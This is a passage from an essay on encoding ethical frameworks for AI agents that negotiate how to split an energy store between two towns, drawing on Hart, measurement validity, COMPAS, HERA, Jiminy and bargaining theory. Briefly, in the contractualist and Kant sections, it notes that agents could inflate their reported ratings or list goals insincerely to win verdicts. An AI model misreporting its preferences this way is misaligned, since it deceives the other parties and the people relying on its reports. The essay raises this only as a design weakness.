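In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues that even the word "vehicle" can be unclear. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly applies to cars and buses, but may or may not apply to roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty about borderline cases "open texture", and thinks that general terms in ordinary language always have it.

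In his view, more detailed rules would not remove it, because legislators can't foresee every combination of circumstances and haven't decided what they want in the cases they haven't imagined. When they banned cars, they chose quiet over driving, but they have not yet chosen between quiet and letting a child play with a toy. Fixing the meaning of "vehicle" completely would force them to make that second choice "in the dark".

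Suppose the towns' definition of need excludes swimming pools by name. In January the boiler fails at a care home in North, and the staff move the residents into the pool hall, the warmest large building in town. The definition now gives no weight to the energy keeping frail people alive. Almost everyone in either town would want an exception, but an agent that applied the formula exactly would not make one.

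AI agents could reduce the first of Hart's difficulties by generating thousands of unusual cases and asking the residents about each before signing anything. That wouldn't necessarily remove open texture, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2023) interprets open texture as a property of concepts themselves, not only a result of unforeseen events. An imperfect definition would still be enough for the towns if its results rarely surprised them.

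Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958 over the rule banning vehicles from a park, thought the problem extended even to things that are plainly vehicles. His example was a working military truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. It is far from clear that the rule should exclude the truck. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller concluded a rule's language could never settle a case by itself.

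Hart's more practical answer is that some kinds of conduct suit fixed rules better than others. A rule against killing works because very few circumstances change how people regard a killing. Proper care depends much more on the circumstances, so courts apply a general standard of reasonable care case by case. By this test, the towns could safely write home heating and hospital wards into their definition and leave the pool to somebody's judgement.

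### When a measure stands in for a concept

Even if the towns knew exactly what they meant by need, they would still have to measure it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from the measure that stands in for it. Income, for example, can stand in for social and economic status, but it understates the status of a wealthy artist who earns little. They argue that many harms researchers have blamed on unfair software come from such mismatches between construct and measure.

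In one of their examples, US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The programmes are meant for patients with the greatest care needs, but many of the software systems predict costs instead. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had very different past costs from white patients with similar needs. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such system and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

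The towns would make a similar mistake if they measured need by how much energy each of them used last January. North's pool would count in full because it was heated. A family in South that couldn't afford heating would add nothing to South's need, because it sat in the cold. Jacobs and Wallach describe one kind of reliability and seven kinds of validity that help to expose such errors:

| Check | What the towns could ask about last January's energy use |
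|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Would the figure change much if the month began a few days later? |
| Face validity | Do the totals look plausible to people who know the towns? |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything that belongs to need, such as cold homes, and leave out everything else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with a trusted measure, such as a survey of households? |
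| Discriminant validity | Does it follow wealth more closely than need should? |
| Predictive validity | Do more people fall ill when a town gets less than its measured need? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know, such as that badly insulated homes need more heat? |
| Consequential validity | What will the towns do once their shares depend on it? |

The last check matters because people change their behavior to score better on a measure. Some American school districts rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, which encouraged teaching to the test. North could similarly keep its pool hot all January to raise next year's share. The teacher ratings also failed the first check. One experienced New York teacher received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

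The measurement argument is the most useful of these objections to an engineer, because it identifies errors that people can fix. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so the towns could subtract the pool, add an estimate for cold homes and get a better measure. But to run the content check, they must already know what counts as need. If they disagree about the pool, they can use the check to locate the disagreement, but not to decide who is right.

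The choice of unit can also hide a judgement. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, points out that a principle of distribution consists of a measure, which is what people are dividing, and a rule for dividing it. Anyone who describes a dispute as one about allocating resources has already chosen resources as the measure. Amartya Sen and other philosophers object to this measure because people with equal resources can differ greatly in what they are able to do, for example because of a disability. If South's houses lose heat twice as fast as North's, a unit of energy keeps fewer people warm in South. The agents might therefore count warm residents instead of units of energy, which seems closer to what people care about but harder for the other side to verify.

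### Two exact definitions of fairness: the COMPAS dispute

American courts have used COMPAS, a program developed by the company Northpointe, to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that the scores were fair because about the same fraction of Black and white defendants with high-risk scores went on to reoffend.

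ProPublica and Northpointe each had a precise definition of fairness, and both had calculated correctly. ProPublica's standard, which Chouldechova (2017) calls "error rate balance" in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires the two groups to have equal rates of false alarms and of missed reoffenders. Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, requires that the same share of people flagged as high risk reoffend in each group. Chouldechova showed that no system can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it makes no false alarms. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

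Her proof uses an equation that holds for any group:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value] × (1 − miss rate)

The base rate is the fraction of the group who reoffend. The predictive value is the fraction of people the system rates high risk who reoffend. The miss rate is the fraction of reoffenders it rates low risk, and the false positive rate is the fraction of non-reoffenders it rates high risk.

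Suppose two groups of 600 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. The system has a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (65%) | 195 | 156 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 325 | 260 |
| People rated high risk who don't reoffend | 130 | 104 |
| All people who don't reoffend | 300 | 360 |
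| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The third row follows from the second, because reoffenders must make up 60% of everyone rated high risk. Group A has more reoffenders, so the system has to rate more people high risk to catch the same proportion of them, and 40% of those ratings are false alarms. Group A also has fewer people who don't reoffend, 300 instead of 360, so the false alarms affect a larger share of them. To equalise the false positive rates, the designers would have to let the predictive value or the miss rate differ between the groups.

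Other definitions conflict in similar ways. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg and colleagues, proves that numerical scores can meet three conditions together only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The conditions are that a given score means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend do too. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) compares how many people COMPAS rated high risk with how many reoffended. More white defendants reoffended than were rated high risk, while fewer Black defendants reoffended than were rated high risk. By that standard COMPAS was harsher on Black defendants, even though it passed Northpointe's test.

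Jacobs and Wallach interpret the dispute as one about values, though it looked mathematical. One side cared most that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, and the other that people who would not reoffend should be equally likely to be wrongly rated high-risk in both groups. Jacobs and Wallach complain that the mathematics hid this choice from the people it affected. That may be true of how the debate began, but the proofs also made the choice harder to avoid, since Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides with small improvements to its software. The exact definitions did not fix the underlying data, either. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, which includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest.

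If North's and South's needs were in the same ratio as their deposits, one division would satisfy both agents' definitions of fairness, just as equal base rates would let one system satisfy both definitions in the COMPAS dispute. No division satisfies both with the towns' actual figures, and precise definitions let the agents prove this quickly and stop looking for one.

### Keeping several definitions

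If no single definition is adequate, the shared language could contain several, each with its own label. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that people state which understanding of a concept they are measuring, though some traditions of measurement insist on a single one. The towns might define "need (ordinary use)" to include the pool and "need (essential services)" to exclude it. North's figure would be 80 units under the first definition and 70 under the second.

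This would prevent misunderstandings, but the towns would still have to choose which figure goes into the formula. The labels "predictive parity" and "error rate balance" are clear, but that clarity did not settle which of the two a court should want.

Someone also has to decide what goes on the list. If the companies that build the agents write it, they may include only what is easy to measure. A standards committee might omit a consideration that matters locally, as experts could easily have done with customary rights in the Fijian villages. The towns know their own circumstances best, but they have a stake in the outcome. The towns could let either agent add a definition at any time, without obliging the other to give it any weight. That would keep the list open to ideas nobody had thought of, but also make it easier for an agent to pick whichever definition favoured its own town.

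### Revision and appeal

Another reply is to accept that definitions will sometimes fail and provide a way to correct them. Hart describes how a legislature may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and then leave a specialist body to work out what that means, sometimes after an inquiry and arguments from both sides. The towns could likewise appoint a panel of residents to decide whether the pool counts as need in a month when it shelters a care home. The agents would follow the ruling and treat it as a precedent.

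An appeal can catch errors that testing missed. Teachers with implausible scores often had no way to contest them, even when their jobs depended on the result. But an appeal takes time, and the care home's residents need heat tonight. The agents could divide the energy provisionally and correct the balance next month, which would make up for a shortfall at the pool but not for harm the cold had already done to a resident.

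By the time of an appeal, everyone also knows which town a new definition would help, so a panel of residents might be as biased as the students who knew their roles in the motorcycle lawsuit. The panel would have less reason to favour one side if rulings took effect only from the following month, but a town that heats a pool every winter could still predict what it would gain. The towns would also have to agree on who sits on the panel and whether a majority can overrule one town, because a town that could veto every revision could keep a bad definition for as long as it benefited from it.

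### Learning the meaning from examples

People can often judge cases more easily than they can write definitions, so a computer might learn what need means from their judgements. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues develop a method for this in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method first learns what each value means, and then how much each agent cares about it.

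To learn the meaning, the method uses pairs of options and a number for each pair showing how much better one option serves the value. If people can't supply that number directly, they can rate the options, and a formula converts the ratings:

comparison = e^(first rating) ÷ (e^(first rating) + e^(second rating))

Here e is about 2.718. Equal ratings give a comparison of 0.5. If residents rated the hospital ward 5 for need and the pool 3, the comparison would be about 0.88, strongly in favour of the ward. Training adjusts the score a neural network gives each option until the scores reproduce the comparisons as closely as possible.

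The second stage infers an agent's priorities by finding the weights on the values that would best explain its choices. As with a value taxonomy, the towns could share one learned meaning of need while their agents gave it different weights.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, so both rank the compared options identically. One condition is that a chain of comparisons connects all of these options. If the true score is a weighted sum of, say, six features, comparisons among seven well-chosen options can be enough to recover it for every case. In practice, nobody knows beforehand whether the score has this simple form or which options to choose, so the method needs many more comparisons.

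The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In one, a firefighter chooses between actions such as evacuating people and containing the fire, guided by professionalism and by "proximity", which here means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. In the other, drivers on a road network based on part of Shanghai weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The researchers specified the correct scores for each value themselves, so the experiments test whether the method can recover an existing formula, not whether it can capture what residents mean by need.

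The method also starts with somebody else's list of values and assumes that all the agents understand each value in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say this assumption doesn't always hold, citing the two meanings of fairness in the uHelp example. They think it is more reasonable for some values in medicine, such as autonomy. It might also hold for most of what the towns call need, but it clearly fails for what they call fair.

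Examples can also be ambiguous. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do likewise. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used or how slowly he moved. If a network had learned to score pools low, its examples would be ambiguous in a similar way, since people might have rated pools low because they are for leisure or because they use so much energy. The network would treat the pool hall as a shelter only if its data recorded who was inside and it had learned to take this into account.

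A language model is trained on text about hospitals, pools and why people care about them, so it might handle the care home better. The towns would then have to test how well it measures need. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that researchers use as judges. One of the framework's criteria is whether scores stay stable over time. The towns could ask the model about the pool on different days and in different words, and compare its answers with the panel's rulings. But residents would find it harder to check a neural network's verdict than to redo a sum.

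With either kind of system, somebody chooses whose judgements count. If North's residents rated the pool 4 for need and South's rated it 1, training on the average would train the network to rate it 2.5, which perhaps nobody in either town believes is right. If the towns used only cases their residents agreed on, the network would learn a meaning both could accept, but it would have no examples to guide its rating of the pool.

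## Stating each ethical framework in the shared terms

Suppose the towns decide that the pool counts, so North needs 80 units and South needs 40. Each agent must still work out which divisions of the 90 units its ethical framework permits, which it can do only if someone has put the framework into a form a computer can apply. The simplest form is a welfare function, which gives each outcome a single score.

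### Scoring the divisions

A utilitarian agent could score each division by the total need it meets. Units beyond what a town needs add nothing, so raising South's share from 40 units to 45 doesn't change the score. An agent that cares most about whoever is worst off could calculate the fraction of each town's need that is met and score the division by the smaller fraction. This is called maximin, the principle Rawls defended for incomes.

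Another option is a weighted sum, which multiplies each town's result by a number before adding the results together. Averaging the two fractions is an example. South's need is half of North's, so an extra unit raises South's fraction twice as much as it would raise North's, and the average therefore gives each of South's units twice the weight.

| Division (North–South) | Total need met | Smaller fraction of need met | Average fraction of need met |
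|---|---|---|---|
| 80–10 | 90 | 25% | 63% |
| 60–30 | 90 | 75% | 75% |
| 50–40 | 90 | 63% | 81% |
| 45–45 | 85 | 56% | 78% |
| 30–60 | 70 | 38% | 69% |

The total is the same whenever North gets between 50 and 80 units, because every unit then meets some need. The smaller fraction is highest at 60–30, the division in proportion to need. The average is highest at 50–40, which meets all of South's need and gives North the rest. An agent that claims to "meet as much need as possible" could be maximizing the total or the average. The 80–10 division ties for the highest total but has the lowest average in the table.

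An agent can also combine functions, for example by adding the total to the smaller fraction multiplied by a weight. It will then choose 60–30 however small the weight, because 60–30 already has the highest possible total. Combining is easy here only because the two functions don't conflict.

*Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025) reports a survey that found 21 ethical principles in AI systems. Woodgate and her colleagues also simulated agents harvesting berries, and found that groups whose agents applied maximin were fairer, had higher welfare and developed more cooperative norms than groups whose agents did not. However, which principle does best can depend on the measure used. In preliminary simulations of a shared heating system, Woodgate (2023), in *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences*, found that maximin was best for maximising payoffs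 and egalitarianism was best for distributing resources fairly. The towns could not use either result to decide which measure to adopt.

### Which divisions each framework permits

A framework's acceptable set is all the divisions it permits, and it may permit several without ranking one above another. For a framework that maximises a score, these are the divisions with the highest score. Other frameworks don't need a score. A sufficiency view, for example, holds that what matters is whether everyone has enough. If 50 units would keep North's essential services running and 25 would do the same for South, this view permits any division that gives each town at least that much. An entitlement view holds that the energy belongs to whoever put it in.

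| Framework | What it requires | Units for North | Units for South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The highest total of need met | 50 to 80 | 10 to 40 |
| Maximin | The highest smaller fraction of need met | 60 | 30 |
| Sufficiency | At least 50 for North and 25 for South | 50 to 65 | 25 to 40 |
| Entitlement | Each town's deposit returned | 30 | 60 |

Three of the four frameworks accept 60–30. The utilitarian accepts it because no energy is wasted, the maximin agent because meeting a larger fraction of one town's need would mean meeting a smaller fraction of the other's, and the sufficiency agent because both towns have enough. This is an incompletely theorized agreement, and a computer can find it by comparing the sets of divisions each framework accepts. The same comparison shows that the entitlement view has no acceptable division in common with any of the others.

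The agreement on 60–30 is fragile, though. If South's essential services required 35 units instead of 25, the sufficiency view would allow North at most 55, and no division would satisfy all three frameworks. The sufficiency view and maximin would then conflict, even though both concern need.

### What a score leaves out

A score that depends only on how many units each town gets can't express the entitlement view, which also depends on how each town got them. Suppose South's residents vote to give North 30 of their units for its hospital, and the result is 60–30. Under the entitlement view this is acceptable, because owners may give away what they own. If North's agent took the same 30 units without asking, the result would also be 60–30, but taking them would be wrong under that view.

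Fair procedure raises a similar difficulty. South's residents might accept a 60–30 division after a hearing, or after losing a coin toss both sides had agreed to, but resent the same division if an agent simply announced it.

Duties of care depend on relationships. Suppose volunteers from South have looked after the people in North's care home for years. Many people would think this gives South a reason to help keep the home warm, which an unconnected third town wouldn't have. A formula for met need leaves out this relationship and counts the care home's energy like any other. The agents could record the relationship as a fact and attach a duty to it, but this would probably lose something, because part of caring for people is noticing what they need before anyone has written it down.

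Rights are easier to encode if the designer treats them as limits. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) describes a way to combine rights with utilitarianism, in which other moral principles first rule out forbidden actions and the agent then maximises utility among the rest. Suppose the towns have signed a contract guaranteeing South at least 35 units. A maximin agent that obeys this limit chooses 55–35, where the smaller fraction is about 69%. If the designer instead subtracted 5 percentage points for breaking the contract, the agent would break it, because 60–30 would still score 70% after the penalty.

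A larger penalty would prevent this breach, but it would still treat a broken contract as a loss to be weighed against gains. An agent that subtracts points for every broken contract may break one to stop other people from breaking two. Someone who sees a right as a limit on what the agent may do would usually say that it must keep its own contract even then.

The description of an outcome can include more than energy. For example, the formula could score "60–30, as a gift" as 1 and "60–30, without consent" as 0. This works, but the score is then just a list of permissions written as numbers, and somebody still has to write that list, which holds the framework's content. Several research groups have therefore tried to encode frameworks more directly.

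### Several principles applied to one causal model

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that can judge the same situation by several ethical principles. These include consequentialist calculation, the Pareto principle from economics and the principle of double effect, according to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020). The facts of the situation go into a causal model, which lists the possible actions, their consequences, and what causes what. Each principle is a logical formula that the model either satisfies or doesn't.

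The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis, 2024) sets out a version in which the good must outweigh the bad overall, and nothing bad may be the means to something good. HERA decides what counts as a means by checking whether the good consequence would still have happened without the bad one.

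Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, formalized Kant's rule that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. In their model, an action treats someone as an end if one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them. They offer two definitions of treating someone as a means. The narrow one covers people affected by whatever brings about the goal, while the broad one covers everyone affected by any direct consequence of the action. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

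The definitions lead to different conclusions about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever saves five people but diverts a tram towards a sixth. Under the narrow definition, pulling the lever is permissible because it does not treat the sixth person as a means; the five would be saved even if that person survived. Under the broad definition, the sixth person is treated as a means, and pulling the lever is forbidden because no goal of the action benefits them.

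The same method applies to whether the towns should divide the store 60–30 instead of returning their deposits. South would give up 30 units. This would keep North's hospital warm, which is the goal, but some homes in South would be cold because South would get 10 units less than it needs. Suppose the warm hospital counts for +5, the cold homes count for −3, and returning the deposits scores 0.

The cold homes are not a means to the goal, because the hospital would be warm even if the homes somehow stayed warm too. But South giving up its units is a means, since the hospital would be cold otherwise. The verdict may therefore depend on whether giving up the units is a harm in itself. A modeller who thinks being cold is the only harm would give it no value of its own, while one who thinks South is entitled to its units might give it −1.

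| Principle | If only the cold homes count as a harm | If giving up the units is also a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Permits (+2) | Permits (+1) |
| Double effect | Permits | Forbids |
| Kant's rule, narrow definition | Permits | Forbids |
| Kant's rule, broad definition | Forbids | Forbids |

Two modellers could agree on every physical fact and still get different verdicts from the same principle. Their disagreement about entitlement is then in the model instead of the principle, and the other side may be less likely to notice it there. People also have to build the model in advance, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that the agent can't revise its causal graph when it meets new information or a new environment, such as a pool hall that has become a shelter.

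Kant's rule also depends on which goals the agent lists. If North's agent added the goal of keeping the hospital open to patients from both towns, South's residents would count as ends, and even the broad definition would permit 60–30. An outsider couldn't check whether the agent actually had this goal or listed it only to get a favorable verdict, just as an outsider can't check the beliefs behind a FIPA message.

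### Agreement by argument

HERA applies each principle separately and has no rule for resolving conflicts between them. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed for this problem. The system represents each party by the norms that party endorses, written as "if this, then that" rules. The parties share a language and a list of which statements contradict each other, but each writes its own norms. The others can examine a party's norms, but the party doesn't have to state the theory behind them.

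A norm in the language can impose an obligation, give permission, or classify one thing as another. The third kind, such as "heating the pool counts as a need", is useful to the towns. If South's agent rejects that norm, Liao and colleagues would call the dispute a normative conflict. They call a dispute a moral dilemma when the parties derive incompatible obligations. Distinguishing the two lets the agents see whether they disagree about how to describe the facts or about what to do.

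The system turns the norms and the known facts into arguments, some of which defeat others. It then looks for defensible groups of arguments. A group is defensible if none of its arguments defeats another and its members defeat every outside argument that defeats one of them. If all the defensible groups lead to compatible advice, the system recommends it. Otherwise it moves to the next of four levels.

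The main example is a smart speaker that has recorded signs of a serious danger to society. The speaker must obey the law, which requires companies doing business in Norway to follow European data protection rules. The people in the household want the speaker to protect their privacy but also to report grave dangers. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission when there is a danger.

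| Level | What the system does | Advice about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considers each party separately | Comply with the law, protect privacy, or collect data |
| 2 | Puts all the parties' arguments together | Collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| 3 | Lets arguments combine norms from different parties | Three incompatible sets of obligations |
| 4 | Uses its own rules to rank the parties | Comply with the law and data protection rules, and report the danger |

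Combining the norms at level 3 makes the disagreement worse in this case. Under one of the manufacturer's norms, a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and the law requires companies doing business in Norway to follow the data protection rules. Together, these norms produce a new obligation to follow the rules, which contradicts the manufacturer's wish to collect data without permission. But in a variation by Liao and colleagues, the law instead permits such companies not to protect privacy, and combining the norms resolves every dilemma.

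Something similar could happen with the towns. Suppose that under North's norms, a hospital running short of power counts as an emergency, and the division should follow need. Under South's norms, the division should follow contribution, but the towns may set contribution aside in an emergency. Neither set of norms would defeat South's claim alone. Together they produce a permission that defeats the argument from contribution, so the system recommends dividing by need. South's residents might find this easier to accept than losing by one of North's rules, because South wrote the rule that allows contribution to be set aside.

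If South's norms contained no such exception, the two obligations would defeat each other, and the system would have to rank the towns. Liao and colleagues reject a single fixed ranking of the parties, which they compare to sovereign countries. Their fourth level instead uses rules that rank the parties in particular circumstances, such as one that puts the law above the household when there is a danger. They assume that somebody has supplied these rules. For a speaker, people may well accept that the law comes first. But neither town has authority over the other, and a rule that put North first in cold months would decide the question they were arguing about.

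An earlier version of the system ranked values instead of parties. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) gives the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana and has to decide whether to alert the police. The argument for calling them appeals to legality and health, while the argument against appeals to responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the customer's good and health. Legality is ranked highest and health lowest. One way to compare the two sets is to check whether each value on one side has an equal or higher-ranked value on the other. This favours calling the police, because no value on the other side ranks as high as legality. Another way is to compare the lowest-ranked value in each set, which produces a tie because both contain health. So even parties that shared a complete ranking of values could disagree about what it implied.

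The system's main advantage may be that it can explain its decisions by listing which argument defeated which. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also suggests that argumentation could make it easier to explain an agent's decisions to people. But the parties have to foresee the morally sensitive situations, and the number of possible groups of arguments grows exponentially from one level to the next. In a summary of the work, Liao and colleagues admit that, apart from the obvious engineering challenges, the shortcomings of any such method are hard to evaluate at this point. Their examples show what the system would conclude from given norms, but they don't show whether the parties would accept the conclusion.

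### Comparing individual reasons

*Contractualism* is the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's theory that an action is permissible if people can justify it to one another on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* implements this theory in software that compares individual people's reasons without adding them together. Each reason must concern the person who gives it and be one that anybody in the same position could give.

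In its worked example, a home assistant has information that somebody has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it must decide whether to tell their partner. The smoker rates the information 3 for privacy. The partner rates it 2 for autonomy, because knowing would let them make better-informed choices. A rating must be at least 2 to enter the argument, so both of these count, but the partner's privacy rating of 1 does not. The smoker also rates the information 2 for autonomy, but only the person receiving the information can use the autonomy argument. The smoker's privacy rating of 3 defeats the partner's autonomy rating of 2, so the assistant keeps the secret.

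If reasons are not added together, a hospital patient in North who rated losing power at 3 would take priority over a thousand people in South who each rated a cold evening at 2, or even a million. A utilitarian would add up the cold evenings and might well favor South. The format preserves this moral disagreement, which a simple total of met need would not.

The ratings are a weak point, though. The framework takes its weights from the agents, and the paper acknowledges that agents could manipulate them to control which arguments win. For example, South's agent could rate every cold evening at 4. Even if both agents were sincere, a 3 from North might not mean the same thing as a 3 from South. The connection between a higher rating and a reason nobody could reasonably reject is also informal.

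The paper contrasts its method with one by Adam Wyner and Tomasz Zurek, which looks for statements that all the agents can accept. In their model, each agent filters statements by its own values, which it never reveals in the discussion, and can give up values it weights less heavily in order to agree. Suppose North's agent cares a great deal about need and a little about customary use, while South's cares a great deal about contribution and a little about equal shares. North's agent might drop customary use and South's might drop equal shares. This would settle minor disputes, but need and contribution would still conflict. The contractualist method can decide between them, but only by declaring one side's reason stronger. It therefore suits a judge who wants a verdict, while Wyner and Zurek's method suits a negotiator, who may want a deal.

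### Whether the format favours frameworks that use numbers

A critic might object that any common format will favour frameworks that already deal in quantities. A utilitarian can supply a one-line formula. An entitlement view needs a record of who owned what and how they acquired it, and an ethics of care may have little that fits the format at all. Even the principle of double effect, which many people value as a limit on calculating consequences, needs numbers in HERA to establish that the good outweighs the bad. Woodgate's early simulations used simplified versions of the principles, and Woodgate suggests that logic could represent them more precisely. Woodgate later lists the historical context and power dynamics of people's decisions among the challenges for real-world use. For people who think past injustice affects who should get what, the format would have to include history from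 the start.

The systems above answer part of the objection by showing that a shared language can state a rule without turning it into a score. Lindner and Bentzen's version of Kant's rule uses only true and false, and the Jiminy advisor's norms don't need numbers. The contractualist framework uses numbers, but only their order matters, so its 3 and 2 could be replaced with "strong" and "moderate".

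However, the towns have to agree on a number of units, and frameworks that don't use quantities may be too coarse for that. Dividing the store 55–35 or 60–30 would leave some homes in South cold, so both divisions would look the same in the causal model above and get the same verdict under Kant's rule. A utilitarian or maximin agent can compare any two divisions and say how much worse one is. If the agents negotiate through small concessions, an agent that can only answer "permitted" or "forbidden" will look stubborn, even when its framework is no less reasonable than the others.

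I think acceptable sets are the fairest common format, because every framework's permitted divisions can be listed, even if the framework provides no way to score them. They also avoid comparing one framework's scores with another's. But a list of divisions leaves out how the towns arrived at them, so the agents should be able to attach conditions. The entitlement view's entry would then be "30–60, or any other division that South's residents freely agree to". That view seemed to have nothing in common with the others, but with this condition it would permit 60–30, which gives North more than it put in, if South's residents consented. The towns would have to decide whether South's agent may consent for the residents or has to ask them.

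## Bargaining between frameworks over a division

If South's residents won't give up any of their energy, no division suits both the need view, whose ideal is 60–30, and the contribution view, whose ideal is 30–60. To reach a deal, at least one agent must accept a division its framework ranks below its ideal. A bargaining rule is a formula that selects one such deal. Economists use these rules either to predict what negotiators will agree on or to recommend a good compromise, as an arbitrator would (Kıbrıs, 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*).

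### Scoring the possible deals

Any division between the two ideals gives North 30 + 30t units, where t runs from 0 (the contribution view's ideal) to 1 (the need view's). Divisions outside this range, such as 70–20, are further from both ideals, so the agents can ignore them. Suppose the two views score the rest like this:

need score = 1 − (1 − t)²

contribution score = 1 − t

The need score rises quickly at first, because the first extra units heat North's hospital and the last ones go to less urgent uses. The contribution score falls by the same amount for every unit that South doesn't get back. A 45–45 split scores 0.75 on need and 0.5 on contribution. If the talks fail, both scores are 0.

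A gamble's score is the average of the scores of its possible results, so a coin toss between the two ideals would score 0.5 on both views. Dividing the store 41.5–48.5 scores about 0.62 on both, so even two agents with opposite ideals can do better than tossing a coin.

But the rules use only the scores. As Kıbrıs notes, they treat two negotiations as identical if the possible scores and the result of failing to agree are the same, however different the situations are. South's consent therefore counts only if the scores already reflect it.

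### Four bargaining rules

In the table, a view's gain is its score for a division minus its score if the talks fail.

| Rule | What it does | North–South | Need score | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Makes the product of the gains as large as possible | 42.7–47.3 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gives each view the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for | 41.5–48.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
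| Equal gain | Gives each view the same gain, as large as possible | 41.5–48.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | Makes the total score as large as possible | 45–45 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If s stands for the contribution score, 1 − t, then the need score is 1 − s². The Nash rule maximizes the product s × (1 − s²), which is largest when s² is one third, so s is about 0.577 and North gets 42.7 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each view the same fraction of its best possible score. Both best scores are 1, so the two scores must be equal, and setting 1 − s² equal to s gives an s of about 0.618. The equal-gain rule gives the same result here only because both views have the same best score. The sum of the scores, 1 − s² + s, is largest when s is one half.

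The four results differ by at most 3.5 units, while the two ideals differ by 30. With these scores, the agents would settle most of the dispute by agreeing to use any one of the rules.

There is also some reason to expect haggling to end near the Nash result. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two players take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts. If both play rationally, the first offer is accepted, and the agreed division approaches the Nash result as the players become more patient. Software agents could easily exchange offers this way, though the argument assumes that each one seeks only to maximize its own score.

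### The axioms behind the rules

Economists compare bargaining rules by their axioms, as they do division rules. All four rules treat the parties alike when their positions are identical. They also normally choose a Pareto optimal agreement, meaning that no alternative is better for one party without being worse for the other. They differ on other properties:

| Property | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gain | Sum |
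|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the units of one party's scores makes no difference | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Removing options the rule didn't choose makes no difference | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding options never lowers anyone's score | No | Only if the best scores each party could hope for stay the same | Yes | No |
| Nobody does worse than if the talks had failed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

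John Nash proved in 1950 that his rule is the only one that combines symmetry and Pareto optimality with the first two properties in the table. The second of those properties is the controversial one. Suppose the cable to North can carry at most 45 units. The Nash rule still gives North 42.7, since that division remains possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule lowers North's share to 39.2, because the need view's best possible score has fallen from 1 to 0.75. Someone might reasonably say that the cable shouldn't matter, since nobody was going to send North more than 45 units. But the Nash division might also seem unfair, because the contribution view now loses a larger fraction of its best possible score than the need view does.

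Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the Nash rule because new opportunities can make a party worse off under it. Suppose the best available compromise scores 0.75 on both views, and an engineer then finds another that scores 1 on the need view and 0.7 on the contribution view. The Nash rule picks the new option, because 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75, and the score on the contribution view falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would mix the new option with the contribution view's ideal, perhaps by using each in some months, and both views would score about 0.77.

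Treating the parties symmetrically isn't fully neutral either. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which models bargaining between distant agents that can't communicate, Treutlein (2023) points out that symmetry ignores how much each party contributes to the deal. A weighted version of the Nash rule can allow for this by giving one party's gain more influence on the product. But North gets 38.8 units if the towns set the weights by their deposits and 46.6 if they set them by their needs, so they would still be arguing about need and contribution when they chose the weights.

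### Comparing scores across frameworks

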